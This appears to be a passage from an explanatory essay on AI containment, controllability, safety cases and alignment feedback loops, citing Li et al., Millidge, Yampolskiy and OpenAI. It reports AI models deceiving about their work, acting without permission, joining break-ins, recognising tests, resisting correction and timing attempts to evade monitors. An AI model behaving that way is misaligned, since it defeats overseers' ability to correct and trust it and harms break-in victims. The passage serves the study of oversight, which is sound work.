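They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, because the true risk may be zero and further research could show this. They compare it to the risk from an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question. But nobody can yet measure an AI's goals nearly as well as an asteroid's orbit. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical reply, treats technical progress on alignment as urgent.

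The two views can lead to opposite policies. Restricting powerful AI to a few organisations might help contain a superintelligence, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that it concentrates power. They prefer to make society more resilient, partly by spreading AI widely so that defenders can use it. They concede that encouraging open-source AI could lead to the release of an uncontrollable system if the opposing view is right.

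### Containment and alignment together

*Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) argues that AI safety needs both alignment and control. The paper calls a system controllable if authorized people can reliably stop, override, redirect or limit it while it runs, and it works normally otherwise.

Li and colleagues argue that alignment shapes what a system does by default, while controllability matters when that default is unsafe, inadequate or disputed. This is their reply to the objection that a well-aligned system would stop when told to, so better alignment would eventually make separate controls unnecessary. The disputed cases are the most convincing, because they would remain even if alignment succeeded. For example, a company's pricing agent might do exactly what the company wants, but a court might find the prices illegal. The public would then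 need a way to stop the agent even though it is aligned with its owner.

Li and colleagues also want control to persist, because an order to stop achieves little if the agent obeys it and then looks for another route to the same result. They propose a software layer that stores each restriction and checks every later action against it. They present this as a design goal and do not claim to have built it.

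Good goals also make containment work better. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day. If it is well aligned, it might attempt something dangerous by mistake once in 10,000 actions, and a monitor that catches 90% of these mistakes would miss about one every 100 days. A badly aligned agent might attempt something dangerous once in 100 actions and time its attempts so that the monitor catches only half. Five dangerous actions would then get through every day, which is 500 times as many as with the well-aligned agent, from 100 times as many attempts.

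Developers can explain how their safeguards work together in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case, a method from safety-critical industries, as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before developers continue any reinforcement learning run (training by reward) on the most advanced models.

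The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the three parts of OpenAI's proposal. For alignment, developers would avoid rewarding models for cheating, clean up faulty training data and track whether models recognise tests. For containment, they would attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model to find gaps. For monitoring, they would watch runs live, with a system that alerts a person on call and pauses the run automatically. They would also store agents' transcripts where nobody can overwrite them. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, and OpenAI admits that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

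OpenAI depends more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. As the model moves towards release and gains wider access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system become more important.

A sceptic could object that combining safeguards may hide that none of them is good enough. The company that wants to continue training also writes the safety case, and at OpenAI the reviewers are an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doesn't know whether the proposed safety cases would be enough, but thinks that fully implementing them would be a very large improvement. A written case at least commits the company to specific claims about each safeguard, which outsiders could check if the company published them.

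### Steering an AI's goals by feedback

Beren Millidge argued in February 2025 that feedback could keep an AI's goals on course during recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself or builds its own successor. One worry is that the first version would need exactly the right goals, because small errors might grow with every round. Millidge compares that to reaching Mars by aiming a rocket perfectly at launch. Over 200 million kilometres in a straight line, an error of a hundredth of a degree would put the rocket about 35,000 kilometres off course, roughly five times the diameter of Mars. Engineers reach Mars by measuring the rocket's course and correcting it on the way.

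Suppose that each round of self-improvement multiplies any existing deviation from good goals by 1.5 and adds 1 unit of new deviation. Without correction, the total passes 6,000 units after 20 rounds. If developers remove half of the deviation after every round, the total levels off at 2 units. It levels off as long as they remove more than a third each time, so neither the starting goals nor the corrections have to be perfect.

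| What the loop needs | Rocket | AI that improves itself |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Position of Mars | A measurable definition of good goals |
| Sensor | Tracking of the rocket's course | Tests, and methods for reading what happens inside the model |
| Actuator | Thrusters | Retraining, or direct changes to the model's internal calculations |
| Short delay | Corrections during the flight | A pause after each round for tests and corrections |
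| Acceptable start | Launch in roughly the right direction | Fairly good goals and a willingness to accept correction |

Millidge does not think developers need to understand the model fully. A crude actuator is enough if it pushes in the right direction, as when turning up a dial marked "left" moves the vehicle left. But the sensors and actuators together must cover every important kind of deviation. In the example, a deviation of 0.01 units grows to about 33 units in 20 rounds if the tests miss it.

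The comparison with a rocket overstates the difficulty of controlling AI in one respect. Developers can pause an AI between rounds and inspect all its parameters, whereas engineers can't stop a rocket halfway to Mars. The comparison understates the difficulty in other respects. Engineers can specify the position of Mars in numbers, but there is no agreed way to do the same for good goals. Unlike a rocket, an AI may also recognise when it is being tested and get better at resisting correction over time.

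Pessimists can also reply that the first AI may have the wrong goals from the beginning and accept correction only because it is too weak to resist. The tests might then show little deviation for many rounds, until the AI was capable enough to refuse correction. Millidge's answer is to start with a model that is already well aligned and accepts correction, so that it helps keep its own goals stable. He thought that models such as Claude might already be good enough to start from, although Claude models later took part in the break-ins that Anthropic reported in 2026. His argument makes alignment easier, because the initial goals only have to be good enough to correct, but it does not show that people can do without alignment.

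Developers already run a slower version of this loop, with people directing the improvements. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff trying out a model for long-running tasks found failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring and restored limited access. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied behaviour in smaller runs.

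In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A new version can therefore behave worse than the last one, and tests can sometimes catch the change before release. But such tests are weaker evidence if the model can recognise that it is being tested.

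### Systems far more capable than their overseers

Yampolskiy doubts that people can fully control a superintelligence by any method. Citing Bostrom, he writes that researchers generally agree that limits on capability are at best temporary. One argument for this view is that designers can block only the routes to harm they have thought of, and a far more capable system may find others.

Proofs that no program can recognise every harmful program do not rule out containment, because a filter can reject whatever it cannot verify. Some limits, such as cutting an AI off from the outside world, also require little foresight. But a useful AI has to give people something, such as a drug design. If nobody can understand the design well enough to check it, people have to discard it or trust the AI that produced it. Isolation may therefore make a superintelligence easy to contain only while nobody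 wants to use its work.

Yampolskiy is also pessimistic about alignment. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- **Explicit control:** The car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway.
- **Implicit control:** The car stops at the first safe place.
- **Aligned control:** The car guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- **Delegated control:** The car takes the passenger to a gym without waiting for an order, because it believes that exercise would be good for her.

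As a self-driving car takes on more of the judgement, its passenger decides less. Yampolskiy concludes that people can stay in charge, and give bad and contradictory orders, or let an AI take charge, but neither option gives them both control and safety.

People can mix these arrangements. The passenger could let the car choose the route but keep a brake pedal, much as the delivery company described by Chin and colleagues controls its parcels without steering its trucks. That works only if the car's goals are close enough to hers in ordinary traffic and she can recognise an emergency. Recognising an emergency gets harder as the car's decisions become harder to understand. That difficulty supports Yampolskiy's pessimism about superintelligence more than his four categories do.

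Yampolskiy also writes that there is no such thing as partial safety when humanity's existence is at stake. But a safeguard that cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1% would lower the chance over a century from about 63% to about 10%. That risk would still be much too high, but the safeguard would be well worth having.

He quotes another argument, which applies to both containment and alignment. It is not enough for one developer to make a system provably safe, because someone can alter a copy of it or develop an unsafe system independently, and then distribute the result so widely that nobody can recall it.

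Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, accept part of this pessimism. In late 2026 they argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its capabilities went far beyond what people can understand. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raise those limits as safety methods improve. This resembles what Bostrom called stunting, applied to the whole industry.

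Such limits depend on measurement, and the proposed measure is poor. It combines perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

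### Who chooses the set-point?

Every version of containment requires someone to decide what a system must not do, and that decision depends on values. *The Singapore Consensus* distinguishes verification (showing that a system meets its specification) from validation (making sure that the specification and the system meet people's needs). The proof behind a safety filter provides only verification.

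Suppose a city uses an AI agent to ration electricity during a heatwave, with a rule that at most 5% of homes may lose power at once. The agent can obey this rule by always cutting off the same poor district. If the city then requires it to share the cuts equally, a home with medical equipment loses power as often as an empty holiday flat. The city can keep adding rules, but each one requires a judgement about whose needs matter most, and aligning the agent would require the same judgements.

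Supporters of containment can reply that people agree more easily on unacceptable outcomes than on good ones. Residents who argue about how to spend the city's money can still agree that tap water must not poison anyone. A limit also leaves more decisions to people than a goal does. A rule about lead in the water rules out some actions, whereas an agent that aims to maximise public health might interfere with what people eat.

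This reply is persuasive for harms that have a clear physical or financial threshold, although somebody still has to choose the threshold. A country that allowed no deaths from self-driving cars would have to keep them off the road. If it instead allows one death per billion kilometres and the cars drive 500 billion kilometres a year, it accepts up to 500 deaths a year.

The reply is weaker for harms that depend on context. Nearly everyone agrees that fraud is unacceptable, but the persuasive e-mail in Narayanan and Kapoor's example may have the same wording whether or not its sender is honest. People can therefore agree on what to forbid and still be unable to write a rule for detecting it.

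So containment can reduce the problem of choosing values but not eliminate it. Outside limits are also easier to revise. A city can change its rationing rule and publish the new one overnight, while retraining a model takes longer and may not change its goals as intended. An elected council can also set the limits, whereas developers make most decisions about training. Altman and Brockman likewise say that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

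### Limits cost most where AI is most useful

Tighter limits usually reduce what a system can do. Li and colleagues list excessive refusals and unnecessary human intervention among the drawbacks, but argue that in high-risk uses losing control may do more harm. The trade-off is likely to get worse as AI improves, because people will want advanced systems for work they can't do themselves and often can't check.

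The table compares two hypothetical agents whose owners use only the work that people can check.

| | Bookkeeping agent | Research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a day's work without limits | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Share that people can check | 95% | 10% |
| Value of the checked work | $950 | $10,000 |
| Value lost | $50 | $90,000 |

The owner of the bookkeeping agent has little reason to loosen its limits. The owner of the research agent gives up $90,000 a day by keeping its limits, and that agent is probably the more dangerous of the two. Even under strict limits, though, the research agent is worth more than ten times as much as the bookkeeping agent.

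The most valuable work is not always the hardest to check. A computer can verify a mathematical proof that no person would have found. Narayanan and Kapoor note that developers now use formal verification to prove that code written by AI meets its specification. New drugs have no equivalent check, so researchers must test them on patients.

Competition adds to the pressure to loosen limits. OpenAI says that pausing training of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other developers had comparable standards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mentions slower training cycles alongside the company's new controls. Mowshowitz expects people to do everything they can to undo restrictions on AI agents.

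Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful, partly because of the history of self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and had the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind after losing its licence, and Uber, known for its lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. They contrast this with social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product and market pressure improved safety much less.

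AI agents could follow either pattern. Car crashes are obvious, but two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into didn't notice until Anthropic told them. When victims can't detect a failure or trace it to a company, that company has little commercial reason to keep costly limits.

Evidence that a model is aligned can reduce the usefulness lost to containment. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to a stage with wider access, so a model with better evidence about its behaviour can do more useful work. By contrast, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. It could perhaps have released the model with tighter permissions, but an agent that needs constant supervision saves its users little work. Altman said that the model would not have been good for users.
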